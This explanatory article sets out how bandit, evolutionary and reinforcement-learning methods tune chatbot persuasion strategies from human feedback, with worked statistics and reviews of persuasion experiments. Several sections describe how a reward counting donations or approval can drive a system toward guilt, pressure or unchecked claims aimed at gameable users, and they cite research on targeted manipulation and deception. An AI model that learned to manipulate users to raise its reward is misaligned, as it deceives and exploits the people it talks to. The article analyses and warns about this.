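# How bandit and evolutionary optimisation select persuasive conversation strategies from human feedback

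## How a system learns from people's responses which way of talking works

To optimise a conversation strategy from human feedback, a system tries several ways of talking to people, scores each by how people respond, and uses the better-scoring ones more often. The system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that writes text after training on a very large body of human writing. Researchers have studied this method since the 1930s, first with medical trials in mind, and websites later adopted it to choose headlines and advertisements (Slivkins, 2019, *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*). With a chatbot, the method tests ways of influencing people, and the scores come from the same people being influenced, which causes much of the subject's difficulty.

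### The loop

Suppose a charity wants its chatbot to raise more donations. It could run the following cycle.

1. Designers write a set of *strategies*, each of them a way of conducting the conversation, such as giving facts or telling a story. Papers on bandit algorithms call a strategy an "arm", after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit.
2. A user opens a chat. Whatever the system knows about this person before it chooses a strategy (country, age, past donations) is the *context*.
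3. The system picks a strategy. The rule by which it picks is its *policy*.
4. The conversation takes place, with the language model under instructions to follow the chosen strategy.
5. The user responds by donating, declining or closing the window.
6. A formula turns the response into a number, the *reward*, which the optimiser tries to raise. For the charity it could be 1 for a donation and 0 for anything else, though many other signals could serve.
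7. The system updates its policy so that strategies with higher rewards come up more often, and the cycle starts again.

A *round* is one cycle of holding conversations, collecting rewards and updating. In Slivkins's basic model, each round has one choice and one reward, but a chatbot operator may prefer to hold thousands of conversations between updates.

The system learns the reward only for the strategy it used. If the chatbot told a story and the user declined, the system doesn't learn whether facts would have worked on that user. So it has to use some conversations to try strategies that currently look worse but might be better (exploration), and the rest to use the one that looks best (exploitation). The reward lost by not knowing the best strategy from the start is the *regret*, which *Exploration and Persuasion* (2024) defines by comparing the algorithm's reward with that of the best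 arm, meaning the best strategy. If the best strategy would have brought in 108 donations and the system collected 95, the regret is 13 donations.

Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022), in *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, ran a loop of this kind on real people. Their system chose which charity to present to a participant, not how to talk about it, but the parts are the same. The context was the participant's answers to survey questions, and the policy was a rule for choosing a charity from those answers. The reward was how participants said they felt about donating, with no money changing hands. This is a *proxy reward*, which stands in for the outcome someone cares about. Greenpeace did best when everyone was shown the same charity. Knowing people's politics helped modestly. Showing liberals Planned Parenthood instead raised their average reward by 7.2%,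 and showing conservatives the National Rifle Association raised theirs by 2.6%.

The best-known collection of fundraising conversations shows the problem with learning from old dialogues instead of running a loop. For *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired up workers on an online marketplace for small tasks and had one of each pair try to persuade the other to give part of the task payment to Save the Children. They collected 1,017 dialogues, and 54% of the people targeted donated. In 300 of the dialogues they labelled ten strategies, including logical appeal, personal story and an emotion appeal that covered guilt. Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, later used language models to label the whole collection with a finer list of 41 strategies. People donated in 32.7% of the dialogues that contained an attempt to induce guilt,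 compared with 56.0% of the others.

Guilt may not be the reason fewer people donated when persuaders used it. The persuaders chose their own words as they went along, and someone facing a reluctant partner may well have turned to guilt because the conversation was already failing, as Petrova and colleagues acknowledge. When they adjusted for how positive and how interested the partner sounded, the odds of a donation were still 40% lower with guilt. This adjustment is limited because they measured both during the same conversation, partly after the persuader had used guilt. The labels are also uncertain, since their main model identified guilt in 104 dialogues and the other two in about 35 each, although the gap in donations was about 23 percentage points whichever model did the labelling.

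The main advantage of learning in a loop rather than from an archive is that the system can choose its strategy at random before the user has typed anything. Each strategy then gets roughly the same mix of reluctant and willing users, so a difference in donations reflects the strategy rather than the users.

The difference can still be hard to see. In the donation dialogues, the broad categories of strategy explained very little about who donated (a pseudo R² of about 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). This is partly because the measure was coarse, since a typical dialogue mixed four or five strategies. It is probably also because people differ, and the same person might give on Friday but not on Monday. Such random variation is called *noise*, and it averages out over many conversations.

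*Bias* is error in the reward that does not average out. If the charity counts pledges as donations, and people who pledge under pressure more often fail to pay, the system will overrate pressure by as much after a million conversations as after a thousand. *Drift* is a change over time in a strategy's average reward because the users or their reactions have changed. More data averages out noise but does not reduce bias, and when there is drift, much of the data may be out of date.

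### Bandits, evolution and reinforcement learning

So far the update in step 7 has been a black box. Three families of method can fill it.

A bandit algorithm chooses among a fixed list of strategies, sending more users to those with higher rewards while it continues to test the others. In chatbots, the strategies are often variants of a prompt, the written instructions a language model receives. *Multi-Armed Bandits Meet Large Language Models* (Bouneffouf and Feraud, 2025) describes systems that choose among prompts based on rewards, which can include human ratings.

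Evolutionary search also creates new strategies. It scores each strategy in a population (the score is called *fitness*), keeps the highest-scoring ones, and combines and alters them to make new candidates. *EvoPrompt* (2023) applies this procedure to prompts, but it measures fitness on test tasks rather than by people's reactions.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a language model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, so that highly rewarded replies become more likely. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model this way over repeated rounds of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from other language models playing the users.

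Any of these methods can take its rewards from live users or from a *reward model*, which is trained on past human responses to predict the reward of a new reply.

A bandit can only choose from its list of strategies, so a designer who has read them all knows the worst instruction it could select, although the language model may follow that instruction badly. Evolution and reinforcement learning are harder to check in advance because they can arrive at ways of talking that nobody wrote down or reviewed.

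### Persuasion and manipulation

*Persuasion* here means changing someone's beliefs or actions by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. *Manipulation* means changing them by deceiving the person or exploiting a weakness. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, makes much the same distinction and notes that people often conflate the two.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "persuasion". *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses it as an umbrella term that includes manipulation, and calls the honest kind "rational persuasion". Readers need to check how each paper uses the word, because a finding that a model is "persuasive" may refer only to honest persuasion or may include manipulation.

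The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. One popular test is whether the influence bypasses a person's reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of guilt-tripping someone into a charitable donation, which counts as manipulation by that test. The same paper points out that the test misses cases such as peer pressure and charm, which can be manipulative without bypassing anyone's reason. Real conversations also mix manipulation with legitimate influence. El-Sayed and colleagues give the case of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session. Emotion is not a reliable sign of manipulation, because feelings can carry information that belongs in a good decision. A story about one hungry child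 seems to be persuasion if it is true and the listener can check it and set it aside, but not if the child is invented.

The boundary could be perfectly sharp, however, and a reward that counts only donations would still ignore it. Take two users who each give £5. One read what the money pays for and thought it worthwhile. The other gave in order to stop feeling accused. Both conversations earn a reward of 1, and the update has nothing else to go on. Leaving aside donations with mixed causes, the donation rate of any strategy is a sum:

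donation rate = rate of donations won by reasons + rate of donations won by deceit or pressure

The system records only the total share of users each strategy persuades. A strategy that persuades 10% of users with reasons gets the same score as one that persuades 2% with reasons and 8% with pressure. Holding more conversations measures the total more precisely but doesn't show how much of it came from pressure, and a better optimiser would only find the strategy with the highest total faster.

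There is little good evidence that people punish deception by giving less to a chatbot that misleads them. In the experiments on political opinions reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with how far people changed their minds. The share of a speaker's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. These are correlations, and listeners might react more harshly to a falsehood that costs them money, but they can hardly penalise one they don't notice.

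In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India make decisions about public policy, finance or health. Some first talked to a language model with a hidden goal, while others read information cards. The researchers counted the manipulative cues in the model's messages separately from the changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. They called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because either manipulative or honest cues might have caused the changes. The number of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a high persuasive efficacy score is weak evidence of whether a model used manipulation.

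None of this makes manipulation likely to win. The guilt figures from the donation dialogues, though limited as evidence, point the other way. In an experiment with real money, Hackenburg and colleagues told a language model to raise donations to Save the Children by giving concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The model raised the amount people gave from a £1 bonus by about 21 pence per person compared with a control conversation, while professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. Honest information can evidently score well, but the reward doesn't distinguish it from manipulation, so the outcome depends on which users respond. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful means can bring them to give positive feedback. The system may well learn to use facts if few users are gameable, but it may learn something else if many are.

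### A running example

The charity's chatbot has three strategies. *Information* explains what a donation pays for. *Story* describes one person the charity helped. *Pressure* uses guilt and urgency, and counts as manipulation under the definition above. The reward is 1 if the user donates and 0 if not.

The users belong to two groups, and the chatbot cannot identify a user's group. Group 1 makes up 80% of users and responds best to information. Group 2, the other 20%, is more gameable and responds best to pressure. All the numbers in this example are invented.

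| Strategy | Donation rate in group 1 (80% of users) | Donation rate in group 2 (20% of users) | Average over all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 12% | 6% | 10.8% |
| Story | 9% | 9% | 9.0% |
| Pressure | 6% | 18% | 8.4% |

The last column weights each group's donation rate by that group's share of the users:

average reward = (share of group 1 × rate in group 1) + (share of group 2 × rate in group 2)

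For information, this gives 0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 6% = 10.8%, the highest of the three averages. Information is therefore the best strategy for this mix of users, though a different mix can reverse the ranking.

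## Turning human responses into rewards

The charity's chatbot received a reward of 1 for a donation and 0 for anything else. The charity could instead have counted clicks on the donate button, thumbs up or minutes spent chatting. The choice matters because the optimiser tries to increase whichever signal it is given, and these signals differ in what they measure, how many users supply them and how long they take to arrive.

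| Signal | What it measures | How often it arrives | How late it arrives | Who never supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude change on a 0 to 100 scale | How far a person's stated agreement with a claim moves during the conversation | Once per conversation, if the operator runs a survey | Minutes, or months if the operator asks again | People who skip or abandon the survey |
| Donation | Money given | In a minority of conversations, but no donation counts as 0 | Minutes to weeks | People who give later by another route |
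| Click | Interest in a link or button | More often than donations | Seconds | People who act without clicking |
| Thumbs up or down | A user's opinion of a reply | Whenever a user bothers, sometimes several times in a chat | Seconds | People who ignore the buttons |
| Conversation length | How long a user keeps going | Every conversation | At the end of the chat | Nobody |
| Return visit | Whether a user comes back | At most once per waiting period | Days or weeks | People the system can't recognise when they return |

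A missing response is informative for some of these signals but not others. The system can record a 0 when a user closes the window without donating, but ignoring the thumbs buttons isn't the same as giving a thumbs down. Not returning is also ambiguous, since a user who got what they came for may have no reason to come back.

Attitude change is a common measure in research on persuasion. In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people answered the same three questions about a policy before and after the conversation, and the researchers averaged the answers each time. They compared these people with others who had chatted to a language model about something non-political, because answers can shift a little when a question is repeated. A live chatbot will rarely have this signal, since its users would have to fill in a survey before and after the conversation. The measure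 also has a ceiling, so someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 10 points.

A donation is closer to what the charity wants, but scoring it as 1 or 0 ignores the amount given. In the Save the Children experiment, the language model beat the professional fundraisers partly by persuading more people to donate (6.0 percentage points more) and partly by getting larger gifts from donors (about 13 pence more out of £1). A reward of 1 or 0 would not have reflected the larger gifts.

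Conversation length is very easy to record, but it is a poor proxy for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues limited the speed and message length of one version of their language models. People talked to the limited models for about as long as to the ordinary ones (6.4 exchanges against 6.5), yet their attitudes moved 4.2 points less. Trained debaters were as persuasive as the limited models in only 4.7 exchanges.

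Ratings have a different weakness, because people may score their overall impression whatever the question. After the donation conversations, people rated their partner on 14 statements about seven techniques, including emotional appeals and facts about what a donation achieves. The researchers had told the model to rely on those facts, but people rated it above the fundraisers on all 14. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the answers may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. A thumbs up is even less specific, and some users will give it for flattery.

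### Noise and the number of conversations

Suppose the charity wants to know whether information (10.8% of users donate) really beats story (9.0%), using the invented rates of the running example. After a few hundred conversations story might be ahead by luck. A standard formula gives the number of conversations that a reliable comparison needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

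Here n is the number of conversations per strategy, and p₁ and p₂ are the two donation rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist, which statisticians call 80% power. The square brackets hold the noise, since p(1 − p) is the variance of an outcome that is either 1 or 0. For information and story:

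n = 7.84 × (0.0963 + 0.0819) / 0.018² ≈ 4,300

The charity therefore needs about 4,300 conversations with each strategy. Smaller gaps take many more conversations to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Information and pressure are 2.4 points apart, and telling them apart takes about 2,400 conversations each, while story and pressure are 0.6 points apart and need about 34,600 each. The gap is much larger in group 2, where pressure wins donations from 18% of people and information from 6%. About 110 conversations per strategy would be enough there if the system could identify the people in that group.

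The formula assumes that users are split evenly between strategies and that the operator checks the results only once. An operator who checks every morning and stops as soon as one strategy pulls ahead will declare a false winner more than 5% of the time.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran into the same limit when they coached elite debaters and sent them back to the same task. They had more than 1,000 conversations each from before and after the coaching. The debaters moved people by 1.0 point more after coaching, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 points worse to 2.5 points better, so the coaching may have helped a little or not at all.

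Unreliable judgements further increase the number of conversations needed. The charity might be unable to see donations and instead pay raters to read each conversation and mark whether the user was won over. If the raters get one in ten wrong at random, in both directions, the recorded rates become 18.6% and 17.2%. The gap shrinks from 1.8 points to 1.4 while the noise grows, so the charity now needs about 11,100 conversations per strategy. Two raters who each made that many independent mistakes would still agree 82% of the time, so fairly high agreement doesn't guarantee that a small sample will be enough. More conversations can still show which strategy is better, provided that the error rates are the same for every strategy.

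### Bias, missing responses and delay

When mistakes fall unequally, more data stops helping. The expected squared error of an average reward has two parts:

expected squared error = σ²/n + b²

The first part is noise, where σ² is the variance of a single reward and n is the number of conversations. The second is the square of the bias, b, and does not depend on n. At a donation rate of 10.8%, the typical error from noise falls from about 1 percentage point after 1,000 conversations to 0.1 points after 100,000, while a bias of 3 points stays the same.

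In a hypothetical case, the charity that counts pledges as donations gets pledges from 11.4% of users by giving them information, and 95% of those users pay, so 10.8% of all users donate. Pressuring users gets pledges from 12.0%, but only 70% of those users pay, so 8.4% donate. After a few hundred conversations, the system might favour either strategy. After 45,000 per strategy, it will probably have established that pressure gets more pledges, and the extra data will have made it more confident in the worse strategy.

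Missing responses cause bias when the people who respond differ from those who don't. If a share r of users respond, then

bias = (1 − r) × (average among people who respond − average among people who don't)

The error from missing responses again doesn't depend on sample size, but it shrinks as the response rate rises. Paid experiments have high response rates. In the four experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 3.5% and 5.0% of the people who had a conversation partner did not supply the main outcome. If those people had differed from the rest by 20 points, the average would have been off by at most 1 point. When the researchers followed up months later, about 69% of the people from the political experiments responded, and the same 20-point difference would have put the average off by about 6 points. If only 2% of a chatbot's users left a rating, to take an invented figure, the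 average would be off by nearly the whole 20 points.

A bias that is equal across strategies leaves their ranking intact, but the ranking can be distorted when the strategy affects who responds. Suppose that 70% of users are content after an information chat and 60% after a pressure chat. After an information chat, 1% of the contented users and 3% of the annoyed ones press a thumbs button. After a pressure chat, the annoyed users mostly just close the window, so 1% of each group press one. The share of thumbs up is then 44% for information and 60% for pressure, although information pleased more people.

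Hackenburg and colleagues had a mild form of this problem in their first two experiments, where people who talked to a language model were less likely to drop out than people who talked to a human. The researchers recalculated the comparison under the least favourable assumption about the extra people who stayed, and the models still did better. An operator who doesn't know who dropped out, or how many people did, can't run the same check.

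Some effects of persuasion may not show up in any signal. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* points out that a persuasion attempt that seems to fail can still create doubt, and can influence vulnerable people the testers never considered.

Delayed responses cause bias when the system counts donations too early. Suppose half of the people who donate after an information chat do so the same day and the rest take a week to think, while 90% of those who donate after pressure do so at once. By the first evening, the system has recorded donation rates of 5.4% for information and 7.6% for pressure. Holding more conversations that day would not correct the ranking, but waiting a week would. While it waits, however, the system keeps choosing strategies using old information, and if there is drift, the late rewards describe users who have since changed.

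### The June 2026 experiments

Even a complete and prompt reward may not measure lasting influence. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), are a good test because the researchers collected rewards under much better conditions than a live chatbot has. They held 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. They preregistered all four, setting down the design and main analyses before collecting data.

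Three of the experiments concerned British policy questions. Software randomly assigned each person on arrival to a human persuader, a persuasive language model or the non-political control chat. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell anyone whether their partner was human, and they instructed the models to persuade by providing information.

The human opponents were also recruited for their skill. Some came from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and four elimination rounds. Others were competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned bonuses for doing well against the models.

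| Persuader | Number of persuaders | Attitude change compared with the control chat (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| Language models | 6 models | about 13 to 14 |

No individual human in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average. The models seem to have been more persuasive because they produced more text. They wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

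The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation fell at the same time, from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups of human and machine persuaders in the first two experiments, that number accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone accounted for 75%. These are correlations between group averages, which tend to be stronger than correlations across individual conversations. Still, an optimiser rewarded for attitude change could plausibly learn to make more claims, with little incentive to check them.

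Only the fourth experiment involved real donations. The fundraisers knew the cause, since their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children over seven years. The model raised 14.7 pence more of the £1 bonus than they did (confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1). This result makes it much harder to dismiss the political results as people merely saying they had changed their minds.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the people who answered about politics, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

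The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. It is still some evidence that people in the original study weren't just telling the experimenters what they wanted to hear, since a polite answer shouldn't last for months. But a reward measured straight after the conversation overstated the later political effect about sevenfold. This may not matter to a charity that wants one donation today, but if it wants regular donors, the immediate donation is a proxy reward, and apparently a weak one.

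### Whether the effects carry over to ordinary life

People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation, and the researchers paid them about £12 an hour. Simon argued in September 2026 that outside such experiments it is difficult to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. A month later, in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) guessed that present systems are better at persuasion than a typical person but worse than a typical professional, with persuasion broadly defined to include deception and building relationships. Linch gave more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world than to the experiments, and objected that gifts of less than a pound may be weak evidence about ordinary donations.

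After the American midterm elections in November, Tadepalli (2026) concluded in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world. Campaigns had spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the polls then underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. One campaign that used chatbots to text voters got replies from 1.7% of them.

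This evidence varies in strength. Advertisements are not conversations, polls miss for many reasons, and OpenAI's first report also covers operations that used much older models. The chatbot campaign is the closest match to the experiments, but its low reply rate may explain the missing effect even if the persuasion itself worked. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about one in 25 Americans in an earlier study changed their voting intention after talking to a partisan chatbot. If the same share of the people who replied to the campaign had switched, that would be 1.7% × 4%, or about 7 voters in every 10,000 contacted, which is too few for any poll to detect. Even that estimate may be too high, because David Rand, a senior author of the study, cautioned that voting intentions are not votes.

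Some evidence also counts against the sceptics. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich ran chatbots on a Reddit forum for debating opinions without telling the users. The accounts apparently changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. In an earlier OpenAI test of a similar model, paid raters put its arguments at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, and people who post on that forum invite others to change their minds, so they were again likely to pay attention. The accounts also lied about who they were, in one case posing as a rape victim, which an ethical laboratory study would not allow. So even if experiments overstate how much an honest operator will achieve, they may understate what a dishonest one could.

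Cost is also relevant to the dispute. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign but not transformative. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that people who talk to a chatbot many times might be influenced more than a single conversation suggests, but none of this evidence settles the question.

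For someone designing a reward, the disagreement comes down largely to which people enter the average:

reward per person contacted = share who reply × average reward per conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues excluded people who left before the conversation began or failed an attention check. This makes sense for measuring a conversation's effect, but an operator who did the same would not notice when a strategy's first message drives people away. The experiments are therefore probably a better guide for a charity whose users open the chat themselves than for a campaign that texts strangers.

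Unlike most chatbots, the experiments also didn't reveal who was a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes research by Tomaino and S. Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which found that people argued back less and were persuaded more when they believed they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some were told they were talking to an AI and others a person, but in both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's starting view. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade, and many explained that it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed, so they presumably saw little point in arguing.

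Exercise times are a low-stakes subject, and people may defend their politics or their money more stubbornly. If the pattern holds for those subjects too, it affects the signals as well as the size of the effect. Users who think arguing with a machine is pointless would raise few objections whether or not they agreed with it, so an operator who treats objections in the chat as an early sign that a strategy is failing could miss the failure.

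## Bandit algorithms with an unchanging user population

Bandit algorithms are easiest to understand when every strategy's average reward stays the same. The charity's chatbot then only has to identify which of its three strategies has the highest average. Suppose it has held 100 conversations with each strategy and, by chance, the story strategy has earned more than its true average. All numbers in the running example are invented.

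| Strategy | Conversations | Donations | Observed rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 100 | 9 | 9% | 10.8% |
| Story | 100 | 12 | 12% | 9.0% |
| Pressure | 100 | 8 | 8% | 8.4% |

The system has no access to the last column, so it has to choose a strategy for user 301 from the observed rates. The three standard algorithms do this differently.

### Choosing the next strategy

*Epsilon-greedy* usually picks the strategy with the highest observed rate, and otherwise picks one at random. Epsilon (ε) is the share of random picks. If ε is 0.1, user 301 hears the story with a probability of 93.3%, which is 90% plus a third of the random 10%. Information and pressure have a 3.3% chance each. After the conversation, the system updates the average of the strategy it used:

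new average = old average + (reward − old average) / n

Here n is the number of conversations that used the strategy, including the new one. If user 301 hears the story and doesn't donate, the story strategy's average falls from 12% to 12% + (0 − 12%)/101 = 11.9%. A donation would raise it to 12.9%.

Story will probably lose its lead, since its average will move towards 9% with more conversations and the system will keep trying information in its random picks. But the random picks never stop, and each lowers the chance of a donation by 1.4 percentage points on average. The charity therefore still loses 1.4 donations per 1,000 conversations after the system has found the best strategy. Designers can reduce ε over time, but if they do so too quickly, the system may keep choosing story.

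*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms add a bonus to each observed average, and the bonus is larger for strategies with less data. A common version gives each strategy the score

score = observed average + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of conversations so far. With t = 300 and n = 100, every strategy gets a bonus of 33.8 points. Story has the highest score (45.8%, against 42.8% for information and 41.8% for pressure), so user 301 hears the story. Each further use shrinks story's bonus. If 19 more people hear the story and two of them donate, its average is 11.8%, its bonus is 31.1 points and its score is 42.9%. Information's score has meanwhile crept up to 43.0%, so the system goes back to information. The bonus is so large here because the formula must work for any reward between 0 and 1, including much noisier ones than donations.

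*Thompson sampling* keeps a range of plausible donation rates for each strategy. It draws one rate at random from each range and uses the strategy with the highest draw. When rewards are 0 or 1, the range is usually a beta distribution, a curve with two parameters that both start at 1:

a ← a + reward  
b ← b + (1 − reward)

After the first 300 conversations, information has the parameters (10, 92), story has (13, 89) and pressure has (9, 93). With these parameters, story gives the highest draw about two times in three, information one time in five and pressure one time in eight. For user 301, the system might draw 11.6% for information, 10.9% for story and 7.2% for pressure, and would then use information because its draw is the highest. If the user donates, information's parameters become (11, 92). The range of likely draws narrows as data accumulates, so the system explores less without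 a preset schedule.

### What convergence guarantees

When a bandit converges, the share of conversations that use the best strategy approaches 100%, but the system never completely stops trying the others or makes a final choice. The usual measure of success is how regret grows with the number of conversations, T. If the charity picked strategies at random forever, it would lose 14 donations per 1,000 conversations. A good algorithm's regret grows like the logarithm of T, so it loses about as many donations between 10,000 and 100,000 conversations as between 100,000 and a million.

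Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm that learns reliably on every problem of this kind can do better in the long run. When rewards are 0 or 1, their lower bound is

regret ≳ ln T × sum over the weaker strategies of (p* − p) / KL(p, p*)

where p* is the best strategy's donation rate and p is the weaker strategy's. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can distinguish the two rates:

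KL(p, p*) = p ln(p/p*) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p*))

The bound gives 0.018 / 0.00177 = 10.2 for story and 0.024 / 0.00321 = 7.5 for pressure. The charity should therefore expect to lose at least about 17.6 ln T donations over T conversations, or about 203 after 100,000 conversations and 244 after a million. Choosing at random would lose 1,400 and 14,000 donations respectively.

The bound only describes the long run. At 10,000 conversations the formula gives 162 lost donations, which can't be a true minimum because random choice would lose only 140. The formula gives a lower figure than random choice only after about 12,000 conversations. The best-known guarantee for the UCB formula above is looser still. It limits regret to at most about 778 ln T plus a small constant, which improves on random choice only after some 750,000 conversations. UCB usually does better than its guarantee, but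 a proof of logarithmic regret gives a small charity little assurance.

These results also assume that responses are independent, meaning that, given a strategy's average, one person's response doesn't help predict the next person's. Relatives who discuss their chats break this assumption, as does a returning user who remembers the last chat. A hundred such conversations contain less information than a hundred independent ones, so the algorithm treats its estimates as reliable too early. The averages must also stay fixed, and if they drift, the log T guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee applies to the average loss over many possible runs, and a single unlucky run can lose far more.

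### Earning donations or identifying the best strategy

A charity may care about donations during the experiment or about what it will know afterwards. Athey and colleagues call the loss during the experiment *cumulative regret*, which is the regret discussed so far. *Simple regret* is the expected loss from using the strategy chosen from the experiment's results.

The two goals conflict because an algorithm raises more donations by giving few conversations to strategies that look weak, while a reliable comparison needs plenty of data on strategies that perform nearly as well as the best. A fixed test with 4,300 conversations per strategy, the number needed to distinguish the information strategy from the story strategy, would lose the charity about 181 donations, fewer than the 203 given by the Lai-Robbins formula at 100,000 conversations. However, the charity could choose that test size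 only if it already knew the gap between the strategies, which a bandit algorithm does not require.

Mistakes also matter less when the goal is to collect donations than when it is to identify the best strategy. If two strategies' donation rates differ by 0.6 percentage points, using the worse one loses 6 donations per 1,000 conversations, but telling them apart takes tens of thousands of conversations.

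*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) gives a way to decide when to stop an experiment without knowing the gap between the options' average rewards. The method calculates a range for each option's average reward and drops an option once the top of its range falls below the bottom of another's. The ranges are wide enough to contain the true averages throughout the experiment with a chosen probability, such as 95%. An operator can therefore check the results daily and stop when one option remains, without the added risk of a false winner that repeated checks otherwise create.

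The number of conversations this takes grows in proportion to

[log m + log log(1/Δ)] / Δ²

where m is the number of options and Δ is the gap between the best two. The gap therefore matters most, as in a fixed test, and adding options makes little difference. In simulations with a true gap 25% wider than planned, the method needed about 20% fewer people on average than a fixed test. With a gap two to three times as wide as planned, it saved 60% to 80%.

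Like the standard bandits, the method requires fixed averages. The system must also have had some chance of choosing each option for each kind of user. UCB algorithms can violate this condition because they choose without randomness.

Molitor applied the method to one of the few large bandit trials in which people talked to a chatbot. *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2022) recruited people through Facebook advertisements to chat on Messenger. The chatbot showed them true and false posts about COVID-19 and asked which they would share. Between two sets of posts, some people received a message, such as a nudge to think about accuracy, Facebook's tips for spotting false news or an invitation to make a pledge. Others saw warning labels or related articles attached to the false posts. The reward was −1 for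 each false post a person intended to share and +0.5 for each true one.

In the learning stage, a form of Thompson sampling chose among 40 combinations for 4,761 people. Their average reward was −0.445, compared with an estimated −0.456 under random choice. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.054 to 0.076, so the bandit brought no clear benefit to the people in the experiment. Offer-Westort and colleagues suggest that the algorithm may have favoured combinations whose early results were misleading. This is plausible because there were only about 120 people per combination on average, and the differences between combinations were small.

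In the second stage, with 10,531 new people, the nudge reduced intentions to share false posts by 2.3 percentage points, from 46.6%. The labels and related articles had no detectable effect.

When Molitor ran the elimination method on the data from all 15,292 people, it dropped video training and a set of fact-checking tips after about 1,000 people, two other messages at about 4,000 and 11,000, and doing nothing at 13,000. The other three of the eight options, the nudge, Facebook's tips and the pledge, remained at the end. The pledge may have lasted partly because the second stage left it out, so evidence about it stopped growing. Still, the result suggests that an operator can discard the worst strategies quickly but may never learn which of the good ones is best.

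### Choosing by user

A *contextual bandit* learns which strategy suits which users. If there are only a few kinds of user, the system can run a separate bandit for each. With many characteristics, it usually fits a regression for each strategy:

predicted reward = baseline + effect₁ × characteristic₁ + effect₂ × characteristic₂ + …

Linear versions of Thompson sampling draw the baseline and effects at random from their plausible values, then use the strategy with the highest prediction. Linear UCB algorithms add a bonus to uncertain predictions.

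So far the charity's chatbot has been unable to tell its two groups apart. If it could, it would use information in group 1 and pressure in group 2:

0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 18% = 13.2%

This compares with 10.8% when everyone gets information. All of the gain of 24 donations per 1,000 conversations comes from using pressure on the more gameable group. The system would learn this rule fairly quickly, because about 220 conversations per strategy are enough to distinguish pressure from story, the next-best strategy in group 2.

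A real system would have to guess each user's group from imperfect clues. If it guesses correctly for 80% of the people in each group, it will place 32% of users in group 2, but half of them will really belong to group 1, where pressure works worst. Pressure still produces the highest donation rate in this mixed set (12%, against 9% for information), so the bandit uses it on all of them. The overall donation rate rises to only 11.8%, but because it rises, the bandit is still rewarded for following this rule.

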